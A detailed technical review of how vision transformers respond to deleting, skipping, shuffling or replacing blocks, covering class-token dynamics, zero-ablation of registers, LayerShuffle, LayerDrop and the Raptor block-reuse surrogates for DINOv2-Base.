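Su, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Depth Pruning for Vision Transformers*, found that removing one attention sublayer from DeiT-Small usually lowered accuracy by less than 5%, but removing only the nonlinear function inside one MLP usually reduced it to 0.1%, which is chance. After ten epochs of fine-tuning, both kinds of altered model reached similar accuracy. The immediate loss therefore depends heavily on how well the remaining layers handle unfamiliar input, and it can be large even when the model could learn to work without the removed part.

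The claim that only the first block is indispensable holds up reasonably well for DeiT, though DeiT-Small also relies heavily on block 1. The claim looks doubtful for ViT-Small and ViT-Base. To settle this, someone would need to delete only the last block from these models, keep the original head and report the accuracy.

Replacing a middle block can also greatly reduce accuracy. With a new head, replacing block 8 of DINOv2-Base lowered ImageNet accuracy by 17.62 points, while the smallest drop from replacing any block was 0.73 points. Layer 6 of the language model Qwen3-8B stood out similarly in Garcia's deletion tests.

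### How far a skipped block disturbs later ones

Accuracy shows the effect of skipping a block only if that effect reaches the classifier. *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, October 2026) measures the effect inside the network by skipping one block at a time and recording how much the residual stream changes at each later block, relative to the intact model. It maps these changes in two kinds of model trained without labels, DINOv3 and masked autoencoders (MAE). MAEs learn by reconstructing hidden patches.

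The study compares two ways of training the same 24-block architecture. One model has all 24 blocks from the start. The other starts with four, and the researchers periodically copy four of its blocks and insert the copies during training until it also has 24. Both train on the same amount of data.

Skipping the earliest blocks disturbed the blocks after them more in the grown models than in the models of fixed depth, while skipping many of the late blocks disturbed the blocks after them less. The difference was large for MAE and smaller for DINOv3. For MAE, the stronger effect of skipping early blocks persisted after 500,000 training steps, ten times the usual length, even though the copied blocks had become less similar by then. A block's influence therefore depends on how the network reached its full depth, not only on architecture and data.

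Classifiers trained at intermediate depths support this result. In the grown MAE, their accuracy approaches its final level around blocks 16 to 18, while in the fixed-depth model it still improves mainly in the later blocks. Growth seems to shift useful computation from later blocks to earlier ones.

The maps don't show which blocks a classifier needs. A block that changes the residual stream a lot may not affect the predicted label, which may depend on a small change to the class token. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also trained their own DINOv3 models on ImageNet-1K, whereas Viespoli and Nanni used a released model distilled from a much larger one. The maps therefore can't explain why the released model lost accuracy in every test.

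## What the class token does in the last blocks

The original vision transformer classifies an image from the class token alone, so a late block could determine the label by changing that token without changing any patch tokens.

### Patches settle before the class token does

Bhojanapalli and colleagues correlated the outputs of every pair of blocks on 4,096 images. With all tokens included, the later blocks of ViT-Large/16 formed one large group with highly correlated outputs, so the patch tokens changed only slightly there. The class token changed slowly in the early blocks and rapidly in the later ones.

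Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same division by computing the ratio ‖z‖ / ‖f(z)‖ for each sublayer, where z is the token on the skip connection and f(z) is what the sublayer adds to it. A high ratio means the token passes through almost unchanged. In a ViT-Base/16 trained on ImageNet, the ratio was high for the class token and lower for the patches in the first half of the network, and this reversed in the second half.

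Most of the change to the class token in the last blocks came from the MLPs, but removing attention does more damage than removing MLPs. These findings are compatible because the length of the vector a layer adds is a poor guide to its importance. Attention may add a short vector that carries new information about the image, and the MLP may then turn that vector into a much longer one.

Raghu and colleagues also trained models in which one block had no skip connections. This is the opposite of skipping a block, which removes the sublayers and keeps the path around them. Performance fell by 4% when the block was in the middle, and the representations before and after it had little in common. Because the models were trained without those connections, the result shows how much a vision transformer depends on each skip connection during training, but little about how a trained model would perform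 if one were removed.

Every block applies the same weights to all its tokens, so a late block can treat the class token differently only because the token's values differ. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that some dimensions of the stream are active for only one type of token, which allows the normalization layers to act differently on each type. The paper argues that models use capacity to separate the two types, and proposes giving each type some layers of its own.

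Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, measured the movement of each token type in DINOv2-Giant, in a version with four register tokens. Because the vectors grow longer with depth, they compared directions only. Their angular speed is the angle between a token's direction before and after a block:

s = arccos(x̂ₖ₊₁ · x̂ₖ)

where x̂ₖ is the token after block k, scaled to length 1. Averaged over 10,000 ImageNet images, the registers turned slowly and steadily, the patches turned faster, and the class token made a sharp turn near the end. The registers were also the first to approach their final direction, followed by the patches. The class token got there only in the last phase. DINOv2 learned without labels, so the late turn doesn't depend on training for classification.

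### Small changes to a patch can still carry the class

A patch vector may gain information about the label even when its direction barely changes. Suppose the vector has length 10 and a late block adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new patch vectors is 0.98, but for a classifier that uses only the component along the added direction, the input rises from 0 to 2.

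In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) took the classification head of a ViT-Base/16, which had been trained on the class token, and applied it to one patch position at a time. The intact model scored 84.20% on ImageNet. With the head applied to a single patch, accuracy averaged 75.75% across positions and reached 80.16% at the best one. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block spreads the same global information over all tokens, much as average pooling would. This is compatible with the finding by Jacobs and colleagues that the patches of DINOv2-Giant increasingly move in a common direction in the late blocks.

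Raghu and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they trained linear classifiers on individual tokens of a ViT-Base/32, using ten labelled images per class. The classifiers for single patches did poorly even at the end of the network. The two studies used different checkpoints and different kinds of head, and neither tested which difference matters. Late blocks make only small changes to the patch tokens, but the amount of class information they add seems to vary between models.

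The patches can also acquire class information without the class token. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (2023) measures how clearly the head's weights identify the correct class in the last block's patch tokens. Cutting attention between patches lowered this score from 60.73% to 0.12%, while cutting attention between the patches and the class token left it unchanged.

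### Cutting attention early and late

If the last blocks work mainly on the class token, attention between patches should no longer be necessary there. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tested this on a ViT-Base/16 pretrained on JFT-300M. In some blocks, they removed all attention except that between patches and the class token, without retraining the model or changing anything else. This had relatively little effect on accuracy in the last few blocks but caused a large loss in the first few.

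They also limited attention between patches to a maximum distance, this time throughout the network. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance shrank. Blocking attention between the same number of randomly chosen pairs usually reduced accuracy more, so the models depend more on attention between nearby patches than between distant ones.

Ghiasi and colleagues kept the class token apart from the patches in blocks 1 to 11 and let them interact only in block 12. The class token that entered block 12 came from running the network on that token alone, so it was identical for every image. The altered model still classified 78.61% of images correctly. One block is therefore enough for the class token to collect most of the information needed for classification, at least when the patches have already gone through eleven blocks. Deleting the last block of this altered network would reduce accuracy to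 chance, because the head would receive the same vector for every image. The loss should be smaller in the intact network, where the class token has already collected some information before block 12.

### Class tokens that enter late by design

In *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021) trained networks with this late start instead of imposing it after training. They argue that the usual design gives the same weights two conflicting tasks: guiding attention between patches and summarizing the image for the classifier. They first inserted the class token at different depths in DeiT-Small, which has 12 blocks.

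The CaiT architecture has two stages. The first consists of ordinary blocks that process only patches. In the second, usually two layers long, the patch embeddings stay fixed and only the class token changes. It attends to the patches and to itself, then passes through an MLP.

| Design | Blocks without class token | Blocks with class token | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Small | 0 | 12 | 79.9% |
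| Late insertion | 2, 4 or 8 | 10, 8 or 4 | 80.0% |
| Late insertion | 10 | 2 | 80.5% |
| Late insertion | 11 | 1 | 80.3% |
| Average pooling | 12 | none | 80.3% |
| Frozen patches | 9 | 3 | 79.6% |
| Frozen patches | 10 | 2 | 80.3% |
| Frozen patches | 11 | 1 | 80.6% |
| Frozen patches | 12 | 2 | 80.8% |

The differences are small, and some may be chance variation between training runs, but a class token present for only one block does no worse than one present for all twelve. Ghiasi and colleagues' model lost 5.6 points when they imposed a similar restriction after training, so most of that loss probably came from the sudden change rather than from a need for an early class token.

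CaiT is an extreme case in which the late blocks affect the label without changing the patches. Deleting its whole second stage would reduce classification to chance but leave every patch unchanged, so a task that uses only the patches would be unaffected.

Ordinary vision transformers don't have such a clean division, because their patches can attend to the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) shows that this matters in DINOv2-Large, a 24-block model in which some background patches end up with very long vectors and attract much of the class token's attention. Ma and colleagues traced these patches through the network on 100 images. Around blocks 13 to 15, the patches began to attend strongly to the class token, giving it up to 40% of their attention. Their vectors lengthened sharply from about block 17, and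 the class token began to concentrate on them around blocks 18 to 20.

To test whether the first step causes the others, Ma and colleagues capped how much attention any patch could give the class token. Lower caps produced shorter vectors. When they blocked this attention completely, the vectors' average length fell from 523 to 124, and the share of the class token's attention that went to them fell from 0.286 to 0.115. Blocking it also improved the model on several tasks that use the patches, including object discovery.

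The class token therefore influences the patches of DINOv2-Large well before its own late turn. If skipping a middle block changes the class token, the change can spread to the patches and return to the class token later. Accuracy after the skip doesn't distinguish this route from direct damage to the patches.

### Small disturbances and zeroed tokens

Jacobs and colleagues tested the stability of DINOv2-Giant by adding a small random vector to a token at one depth and measuring how far the token's final direction moved. The effect on patch tokens shrank the later they added the vector, while the effect on the class token grew towards the end of the network.

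They interpret the falling curve for patches as a sign that the network dampens disturbances. Damping alone would make the curve rise, since an early disturbance passes through more blocks that could dampen it. One possible reason for the fall is that the stream's vectors are shorter early on, so adding a vector of fixed length changes a token's direction more and alters more of what later blocks add. Better evidence of damping is that disturbed tokens, on average, bent back towards their original path.

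The rising curve for the class token fits its late turn. Later blocks can still correct the token after an early disturbance, but few blocks remain to correct it after a late one. This is indirect evidence about skipping a block, which removes a specific and possibly large contribution rather than adding random noise.

A harsher way to test a token's role is to overwrite it with zeros. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, did this to the register tokens after every block, including the last. They repeated the test with three replacements more plausible than zeros: the registers' average values, random noise with the same mean and variance, and registers taken from other images. The table shows the results for the small models, which have 12 blocks each. Classification is ImageNet accuracy, and segmentation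 measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

| Registers | DINOv2, classification | DINOv3, classification | DINOv2, segmentation | DINOv3, segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 67.3% | 62.0% | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 61.7% | 47.6% |
| Average values | 67.0% | 62.1% | 71.6% | 78.6% |
| Matched noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% | 78.6% |
| From other images | 67.8% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 78.6% |

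The rows that don't use zeros show that these tasks don't need the information a register holds about the particular image. The models do need something register-like in those positions, since other tokens attend to them. In the last block, the class token gives 18% of its attention to the registers in DINOv2 and 29% in DINOv3. Replacing the registers with zeros disrupts this attention, and the disruption grows from block to block, so the results with zeros alone make the registers look indispensable.

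Any test that sets something to zero can have the same problem, but how serious it is depends on the token. Zeroing four random patches lowered the small models' accuracy by at most about 1 point. Zeroing the class token reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, and so did replacing it with its average. Parodi and colleagues take this as evidence that the class token holds information specific to the image. But they also overwrote the token after the last block, so the classifier received the same input for every image and the test couldn't have come out differently.

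Tasks that use the patches are more informative here. In the small DINOv2 without registers, zeroing the class token lowered the segmentation score from 70.8% to 33.7%, while in the versions with registers the score fell by less than 1 point. Zeroing may overstate the first loss too, but the contrast suggests that registers take over a role that the class token otherwise plays for the patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that the class token can draw on the registers as well as the patches, so its output need not be a summary of patch features alone.

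Skipping a block is milder than zeroing a token, because each token keeps the value it had before the block. But skipping sets the block's contribution to zero, and later blocks may depend on that contribution's usual size and direction even where its details don't matter. Block 6 of DINOv2-Base seems to be an example, since accuracy collapsed when Cannistraci and colleagues deleted it but hardly fell when they replaced it with a linear map. Replacing a block's contribution with its average over many images, computed separately for the class token and the patches, would distinguish the effect of losing its usual size and direction from the effect of losing its details.

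### Average pooling instead of a class token

A vision transformer can classify an image from the average of its final patch tokens instead of a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues at first got very poor results this way, but traced the problem to the learning rate. With a suitable rate, averaging worked about as well as a class token. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer* (2021) found that averaging slightly improved accuracy and greatly improved robustness to deliberately manipulated images.

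The late blocks of a vision transformer behave differently depending on whether it was trained with a class token or with average pooling. Raghu and colleagues trained a ViT-Base/32 of each kind and fitted linear classifiers at every depth. In the model trained with average pooling, a single patch from the last block classified images almost as well as the average of all patches, so by then nearly every patch held the global information. Patches in the higher layers of pooled models also kept less information about their own position in the image than patches in the class-token model, which still corresponded to their positions.

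Fitting one of these classifiers after block k amounts to deleting every later block and refitting the head. For the model with a class token, Raghu and colleagues compared a head on that token with a head on the average of all tokens. The two did equally well until the last several blocks, where accuracy kept rising for the class token but stopped rising for the average. Removing those blocks would therefore lower accuracy somewhat for the class-token head and hardly at all for the head on the average.

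*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a CLIP ViT-Large/14, where classification from the class token was less accurate than from the average patch in the middle layers and became more accurate only in the final ones. In the small models that Parodi and colleagues tested, classification from the class token became accurate only in the last two of 12 blocks. Matching corresponding patches between two images worked best halfway through the network, except in DINOv3, where it still worked well at the end.

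### Is the fragile part the token that the head uses?

These results support the hypothesis that late blocks are fragile because the token that supplies the output depends on them, while the rest of the representation can do without them. The segmentation result by Cannistraci and colleagues also supports it, since replacing the last block of ViT-Small barely affected a task that uses the patches. But DeiT-Small also classifies from its class token, and replacing any of its late blocks lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so the hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. A class token that changes late seems to make fragility possible, and training seems to determine how severe it is. The type of head matters as well. The public ImageNet head for DINOv2, which Jacobs and colleagues used as a starting point, uses the average of the patches as well as the class token, which could reduce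 the effect of losing a late block.

When a language model generates the next word, the last position of the text has a role similar to the class token's. The output at that position determines the prediction, and the last block's outputs at earlier positions don't affect it. As in CaiT, information flows only one way, because earlier positions can't attend to later ones.

Tests based on perplexity, however, score the prediction at every position, so if the hypothesis is right, late layers should matter throughout the text. The fragile last layers of Llama2-7B fit this, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions when Lad and colleagues swapped the last two layers. Like the DeiT-Small result, this suggests that a token isn't always fragile when the output is read from it.

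A deletion profile for a model with average pooling would help to show whether the late blocks' fragility comes from the class token, but no one appears to have published one for a plain vision transformer. Swin models use average pooling, as *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) notes, and Viespoli and Nanni deleted blocks from SwinV2. However, the first eight blocks they removed didn't include the model's last two, and its stages would also complicate the comparison. If a pooled model had robust late blocks, the fragility would come from the class token specifically. If its late blocks were fragile too, the cause could be that they change whatever the head uses, which in a pooled model is every patch.

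Changing the design also changes the patch representations, so a cleaner experiment would keep one trained model and vary only which tokens are used for classification. For each deleted block, researchers could fit one head to the class token and another to the average of the patch tokens, using the same images and labels. If the hypothesis is right, deleting late blocks would reduce the first head's accuracy much more than the second's, while deleting early blocks would reduce both. Dense tasks such as segmentation would also test information about position, but they differ from classification in difficulty, so the drops in performance would be harder to compare.

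Another option is to skip a late block for some tokens only. Skipping it for just the class token should cause most of the accuracy loss that deleting the whole block does, while skipping it for just the patches should cause little. The comparison would have to start with the second-to-last block, because the patches' output from the last block can't affect the label.

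## Running all the blocks of a vision transformer in random order

Freiberger and colleagues ran the 12 blocks of two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B, in random order and measured each model's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 82.61% to 0.13% for ViT-B/16 and from 81.16% to 0.12% for DeiT-B, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Both models had been trained with their blocks in a fixed order. For ViT-B/16, Freiberger and colleagues took public weights pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, then trained them for one more epoch without changing the order. They did this five times and averaged the results.

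### Why this doesn't contradict the language results

The performance of Llama2-7B and BERT-Large declined gradually when Sun and colleagues shuffled their middle layers, but the layers at both ends stayed in place. When all 12 blocks of a vision transformer are shuffled, about 84% of the possible orders move both end blocks, and only one in 132 leaves both in place.

Moving the first block is probably enough to do serious damage. Deleting it badly harmed the original vision transformers, and after a shuffle some other block usually has to process patch tokens that carry no information about one another. The classifier also reads a class token that the wrong block has just changed. The collapse is therefore compatible with the middle blocks tolerating reordering and the first and last blocks being sensitive to it. The vision models are also shallower than either language model.

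The 0.13% average accuracy might still be evidence about the middle blocks if it covers enough random orders. Suppose accuracy is A when the first and last blocks are both in place, and 0.1% (chance) otherwise. Only 1 in 132 random orders keeps both in place, so the average would be about 0.1% plus A/132, and a result of 0.13% would put A at only about 4%. Shuffling the middle ten blocks would then be almost as destructive as shuffling all twelve. However, the paper is inconsistent about how many orders it used. It describes a new random order for every forward pass, but explains one odd result by referring to five random orders. Five orders would include one with both end blocks in place only about 4% of the time, so the average would not be evidence about the middle blocks.

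### The milder tests are missing

No one appears to have published a test that shuffles only the middle blocks of a trained vision transformer or swaps neighbouring blocks. Jacobs and colleagues describe one of their experiments on DINOv2-Base as swapping layers, but they replaced layers with copies of others, so the experiment doesn't test order.

The nearest evidence on neighbouring layers comes from *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2022), which changed the architecture and found that some of a vision transformer's residual layers can run in parallel without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Two parallel layers compute x + f₁(x) + f₂(x), so neither receives the other's output and their order can't matter. This shows that a vision transformer can do well without some of the dependence between neighbours, but not that a model trained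 with its layers in sequence would still work if two of them were swapped.

A fuller test could exchange every pair of layers, as *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021) did with the 66 pairs in BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. The model had been fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task with three possible answers. Exchanging layers that were farther apart generally did more damage, but accuracy was still 62% with layers 1 and 11 exchanged and 70% with layers 1 and 12 exchanged. BERT-base can evidently work with its first and last layers exchanged, as long as the ten layers between them stay in order.

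The same 66 swaps would take little compute on ViT-Base, since they require no training. Eleven of them swap adjacent blocks and could be compared with the adjacent-layer swaps that Lad and colleagues made in language models. KL divergence, which Garcia used for language models, would be a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

### Training with a new order for every batch

Freiberger and colleagues wanted models that could run across many loosely connected devices, where some devices may fail and the order of execution can't be guaranteed. Their method, LayerShuffle, trains a pretrained ViT-B/16 for up to 20 more epochs. For each batch of images, the 12 blocks run in a new random order and the gradient passes back through them in the reverse order, with no other change needed to the network.

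In 20 epochs with batches of 640 images, the model trains on about 40,000 orders, so each block runs in each position more than 3,000 times. But 12 blocks have 479 million possible orders, so an order drawn at random for testing is almost certainly new to the model. What the blocks learn therefore has to work in orders they weren't trained in.

In principle, a block could benefit from a signal about where it is running. Two variants of the method test this:

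- *LayerShuffle-position* supplies the position. The model learns a vector of 32 numbers for each of the 12 positions. Each block attaches the vector for its current position to every token, and a small added network then reduces the result to the model's usual width.
- *LayerShuffle-predict* supplies nothing, but adds a linear classifier to each block. The classifier has to identify the block's current position from the block's normalized output, and its errors count towards the training loss.

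The accuracies are averages over five trained models of each kind:

| ViT-B/16 | Original order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in a fixed order | 82.61% | 0.13% |
| LayerShuffle | 75.22% | 62.77% |
| LayerShuffle-position | 75.28% | 63.61% |
| LayerShuffle-predict | 74.41% | 61.18% |

A vision transformer that is useless when its blocks run in random order can classify more than 60% of images correctly that way if it is trained with random orders. This training lowers its accuracy by about 7 percentage points when the blocks run in their original order. All three versions trained this way are still 12 to 13 points more accurate in the original order than in a random one. Freiberger and colleagues attribute this gap to the starting weights, which came from a model trained with its blocks in sequence. Training with random orders from scratch would test that explanation.

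Supplying the position improved accuracy in random order by less than a percentage point. Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the blocks can already infer their role from their input. They also cite the third variant, whose classifiers identified the position correctly 99.99% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the classifiers' errors were part of the loss, so training rewarded the blocks for making position easy to read. A block could, for example, read a count that the previous block left in the residual stream and add one. Plain LayerShuffle has no such reward, so the result shows that the residual stream can carry a position signal, but not that the plain model uses one.

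### Order and missing blocks are separate problems

*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) introduced LayerDrop, a form of stochastic depth for text transformers. During training, LayerDrop drops each layer with a fixed probability, which was 0.2 in the paper's experiments. After training, a user can shorten the network, for instance by leaving out every other layer.

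LayerDrop also works on vision transformers. In *ADMN*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied it at a rate of 0.2 while training a 12-block ViT-Base to reconstruct hidden patches. With six blocks removed, accuracy on ImageNet was 69.83%, compared with 33.91% without LayerDrop.

Which blocks are missing still matters a great deal, as *Stitchable Neural Networks* (2023) shows for a DeiT-B trained with a much higher drop rate of 0.5:

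| Blocks removed from DeiT-B | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Every other block | 72.7% |
| The last six | 52.7% |
| The first six | 0.2% |

Even heavy dropping in training didn't make the early blocks expendable as a group. The drop schedule may explain this. If the drop rate rose with depth, as in the usual form of stochastic depth, the network was rarely or never trained without its first blocks. If the rate was the same for every block, the network lost its first six blocks as often as its last six during training, and the gap of more than 50 points would show that the later blocks depend much more on the early ones than the classifier does on the late ones.

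Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 with LayerDrop at a rate of 0.2 and compared the result with a LayerShuffle model when only 3, 6 or 9 blocks were left. With the blocks in their original order, LayerDrop was slightly better at nine blocks, where both models scored between 70% and 80%. The two were about equal at six. At three, LayerShuffle scored about 18% and LayerDrop scored close to zero.

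LayerDrop probably fails at three blocks because the network was almost never trained at that depth. At a drop rate of 0.2, an average of 9.6 of the 12 blocks are present, and three or fewer are present in only about one in 16,000 training passes. At a rate of 0.5, this would happen in about 7% of passes, and the original LayerDrop paper recommends 0.5 for very small models. LayerShuffle's 18% is harder to explain, because its training never removed a block. Perhaps learning to accept input from any other block also helps when most blocks are gone.

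Networks that Freiberger and colleagues fine-tuned specifically for three or six blocks did better at those depths than LayerDrop or LayerShuffle. But this approach needs a separate model for each depth, whereas the other two methods each produce one model that can run at several depths.

When the blocks ran in random order, the LayerDrop models failed at every depth. LayerShuffle worked, and its accuracy rose with the number of blocks. The only other model with a high score was the one fine-tuned for three blocks, and Freiberger and colleagues suspect that one of its five random orders happened to be the original. Three blocks have six possible orders, so the chance of this is about 60%.

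Training with LayerDrop evidently doesn't prepare a network to run its blocks in random order, even though dropping blocks, like reordering them, gives the remaining blocks unfamiliar input. With LayerDrop, the remaining blocks always run in their original order, so block 6 never runs before block 4, and a late block processes raw patches only if nearly all the blocks before it are dropped.

### What a block does in an unfamiliar place

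A network could tolerate random order in two ways. Each block might adapt what it does to its position in the order. Or each block might keep its original speciality and add very little when the input doesn't suit it, so that the skip connection carries the tokens on to a block that can process them. Sun and colleagues suggested much the same for language models.

To test whether a block adapts to its position, Freiberger and colleagues recorded one block's outputs on 1,000 images while its position varied. They plotted the outputs in two dimensions with UMAP, a method that places similar vectors near one another. Outputs from neighbouring positions lay close together, and those from positions near the start of the network formed a separate group. They take this to mean that the block does adapt, extracting different features in different positions.

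The plot can't establish this because a block's output includes its input, which already varies with position. Even a block that added nothing would produce outputs that varied with position. Plotting only the vector that the block adds would avoid the problem.

A revised version of the paper comes closer to this by measuring the length of the vector that each block adds to the class token at each position in the network. The lengths vary with position, which Freiberger and colleagues interpret to mean that a block contributes less when its input is unfamiliar.

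LayerShuffle training puts every block in every position equally often, so by the end no position is strictly "unfamiliar" to any block. The reading makes sense only if the blocks keep some of the specialities they had before the shuffled training. The advantage of the original order suggests that they do.

If that is right, each block should add most near its original position, so block 3 should add most when it runs early and block 10 when it runs late. If all blocks instead add little at the same positions, the cause is the stage of processing rather than a mismatch between a block and its input. For example, in the intact models that Raghu and colleagues studied, the class token changes little in the first half of the network, and a shuffled model might keep this pattern whichever blocks run first. A block's contribution would vary with its position under either explanation, so that variation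 alone cannot distinguish them.

The length of what a block adds to the class token is also a poor guide to the block's importance, because the block may be changing the patches, which affect the class token later. A stronger test would skip a block only when it would run far from its original position. If the block contributes little there, skipping it should barely reduce accuracy. The pruning results give some reason to doubt that misplaced blocks do little, because accuracy in random order kept rising as more blocks were added. But the classifier had trained only on the output of all 12 blocks, so part of that rise may come from returning to the usual depth.

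### What random-order training adds

Random-order training also makes blocks from different models compatible. Freiberger and colleagues trained 12 LayerShuffle models from the same starting weights and built 100 merged networks, taking each of the 12 blocks from a different model. Run in random order, these networks averaged 59.68% accuracy, 3 points below the models they came from. Networks merged from 12 models trained in a fixed order averaged 1.87%, even with the blocks in their proper places. The merged LayerShuffle blocks had never trained together, so their tolerance can't depend on close adjustment to particular other blocks. However, the models shared starting weights and training data, and models that don't might not combine as well.

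A vision transformer can tolerate missing blocks without being trained to run them in random order. Viespoli and Nanni found that DINOv2-Giant already tolerated the loss of many blocks, and LayerDrop gives a 12-block model much of the same tolerance. Neither result implies that the blocks can run in any order. Of the training methods compared here, only LayerShuffle produced a vision transformer that still classifies most images correctly when any block may run first or last.

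## Replacing one block with another inside a vision transformer

Shuffling all 12 blocks of a trained vision transformer destroys its accuracy, but some blocks might be similar enough to replace one another. Jacobs and colleagues tested this in December 2025 on the 12-block DINOv2-Base. They divided the model into phases, which are groups of neighbouring blocks with similar outputs, and replaced blocks with others from the same phase or a different one. They also trained new networks in which one block per phase runs several times in a row. They hypothesize that a few blocks, reused in this way, can replace a trained vision transformer's whole stack.

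### Finding the phases

The method measures the cosine similarity between each token after one block and the same token after another. Averaging these similarities over many images gives a matrix with one row and one column per block. Jacobs and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images for DINOv2-Base. High values form squares along the matrix's diagonal, and each square marks a possible phase.

An algorithm then places the boundaries. It gives a phase running from block i to block j the score

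g(i, j) = (sum of all similarities among blocks i to j) / n²

where n is the number of blocks in the phase. This is the average similarity inside the square, including the diagonal, where every value is 1. A partition's score is the sum of its phases' scores. Suppose a four-block network has these similarities:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
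| Block 2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Block 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Block 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

There are three ways to divide it into two phases:

| Partition | First phase | Second phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2–4 | 1 | 6.8/9 = 0.756 | 1.756 |
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 3.8/4 = 0.950 | 3.6/4 = 0.900 | 1.850 |
| 1–3 and 4 | 7/9 = 0.778 | 1 | 1.778 |

The algorithm puts the boundary in the middle. It can't determine how many phases there are, because four phases of one block each would score 4, the maximum. The researcher has to choose the number and can also set a minimum phase length, which matters because a one-block phase always scores 1.

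The algorithm uses dynamic programming to avoid trying every partition. The best division of the first j blocks into t phases consists of a last phase and the best division of the blocks before it into t − 1 phases, so the algorithm solves shorter stretches first and reuses those answers. A 12-block model has only 55 possible divisions into three phases, so the saving matters mainly for deeper networks.

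Counting from 1, the algorithm divides DINOv2-Base as follows:

| Number of phases | Blocks in each phase |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1–7, 8–12 |
| 3 | 1–7, 8–10, 11–12 |
| 4 | 1–4, 5–7, 8–10, 11–12 |

Each finer partition keeps the boundaries of the coarser ones, although the algorithm doesn't require this. Blocks in the same phase could still be quite different, because with skip connections, blocks that each add little to their input have similar outputs whatever they add.

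### The replacement test

Jacobs and colleagues replaced one, two or three blocks of DINOv2-Base with other blocks from the same model and measured accuracy on ImageNet. The model kept most of its accuracy when the substitutes came from the same phase as the blocks they replaced, but accuracy collapsed when they came from a different phase. The paper plots the accuracies but doesn't list them.

The main text calls this "swapping", but the experiment replaced one block with another rather than exchanging the two. If a model still works after a replacement, that is stronger evidence that the two blocks are alike than if it still works after an exchange, because an exchange keeps both blocks. The collapse between phases also doesn't show that order matters there. A model might fail when block 10 replaces block 4 because it has lost block 4, and still work if the two exchanged places.

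Jacobs and colleagues don't report what happens when the same blocks are deleted instead of replaced, so some of the replacements within a phase may have worked because the lost block mattered little. Suppose two blocks each add a vector of length 1. Deleting one causes an error of length 1, while replacing it with the other causes an error of √(2 − 2c), where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so replacement is better only if c is above 0.5. If the vectors are at right angles, replacement causes an error of 1.41, which a network could still tolerate if both vectors are short compared with the stream.

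Distance is another possible explanation, since nearby blocks may be better substitutes whether or not a phase boundary separates them. With two phases, blocks in the same phase are on average 2.5 places apart, and blocks in different phases are 6 apart. Replacing block 7 with block 6, and separately with block 8, would distinguish the two effects, because both are next to block 7 but only block 8 is in a different phase.

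### Networks that reuse a few trained blocks

Jacobs and colleagues trained surrogate networks called Raptor to test whether a phase needs several different blocks. The two-phase version runs one new block seven times and another five times. It takes as long to run as DINOv2-Base but stores only two blocks. Training pushes the surrogate to match the original model's output after every block, which prevents it from producing the right final output through unrelated intermediate steps.

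The first stage of training teaches each new block its own phase separately. The loss initially combines two kinds of prediction. The first predicts the next output from the original model's activations, and the second predicts it from the surrogate's own previous output. The second kind gradually replaces the first. The second stage connects the blocks and trains them together. With three phases, a surrogate trained only with the first kind of prediction scored 3.9% on ImageNet, because small errors accumulated when it ran on its own output. Adding the second kind raised the score to 72.7%, and the full procedure reached 83.0%.

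The table compares the surrogates with the original model and the smaller DINOv2-Small, using frozen networks and trained linear heads. Depth error measures how far estimated distances in a scene are from the true ones.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation, higher is better | Depth error, lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6% | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0% | 0.618 |
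| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6% | 0.607 |
| DINOv2-Small | 80.9% | 44.6% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2-Base | 84.5% | 47.5% | 0.578 |

A surrogate with two blocks keeps 96% of the original's classification accuracy, and one with three keeps 98%. The surrogates do worse on segmentation and depth, where even the four-block version falls behind DINOv2-Small. They apparently reproduce the details in individual patches less well than the information needed to name the main object. Inside the network, the surrogates' outputs also match the original's only loosely, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

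These results show that a compact equivalent of DINOv2-Base exists, but because the reused blocks are newly trained, they don't show that the original blocks are copies of one another. Even the new blocks don't do exactly the same thing each time they run, because each receives a learned signal that identifies the layer it should imitate. This signal added 2.5 points to the three-block version's accuracy during development.

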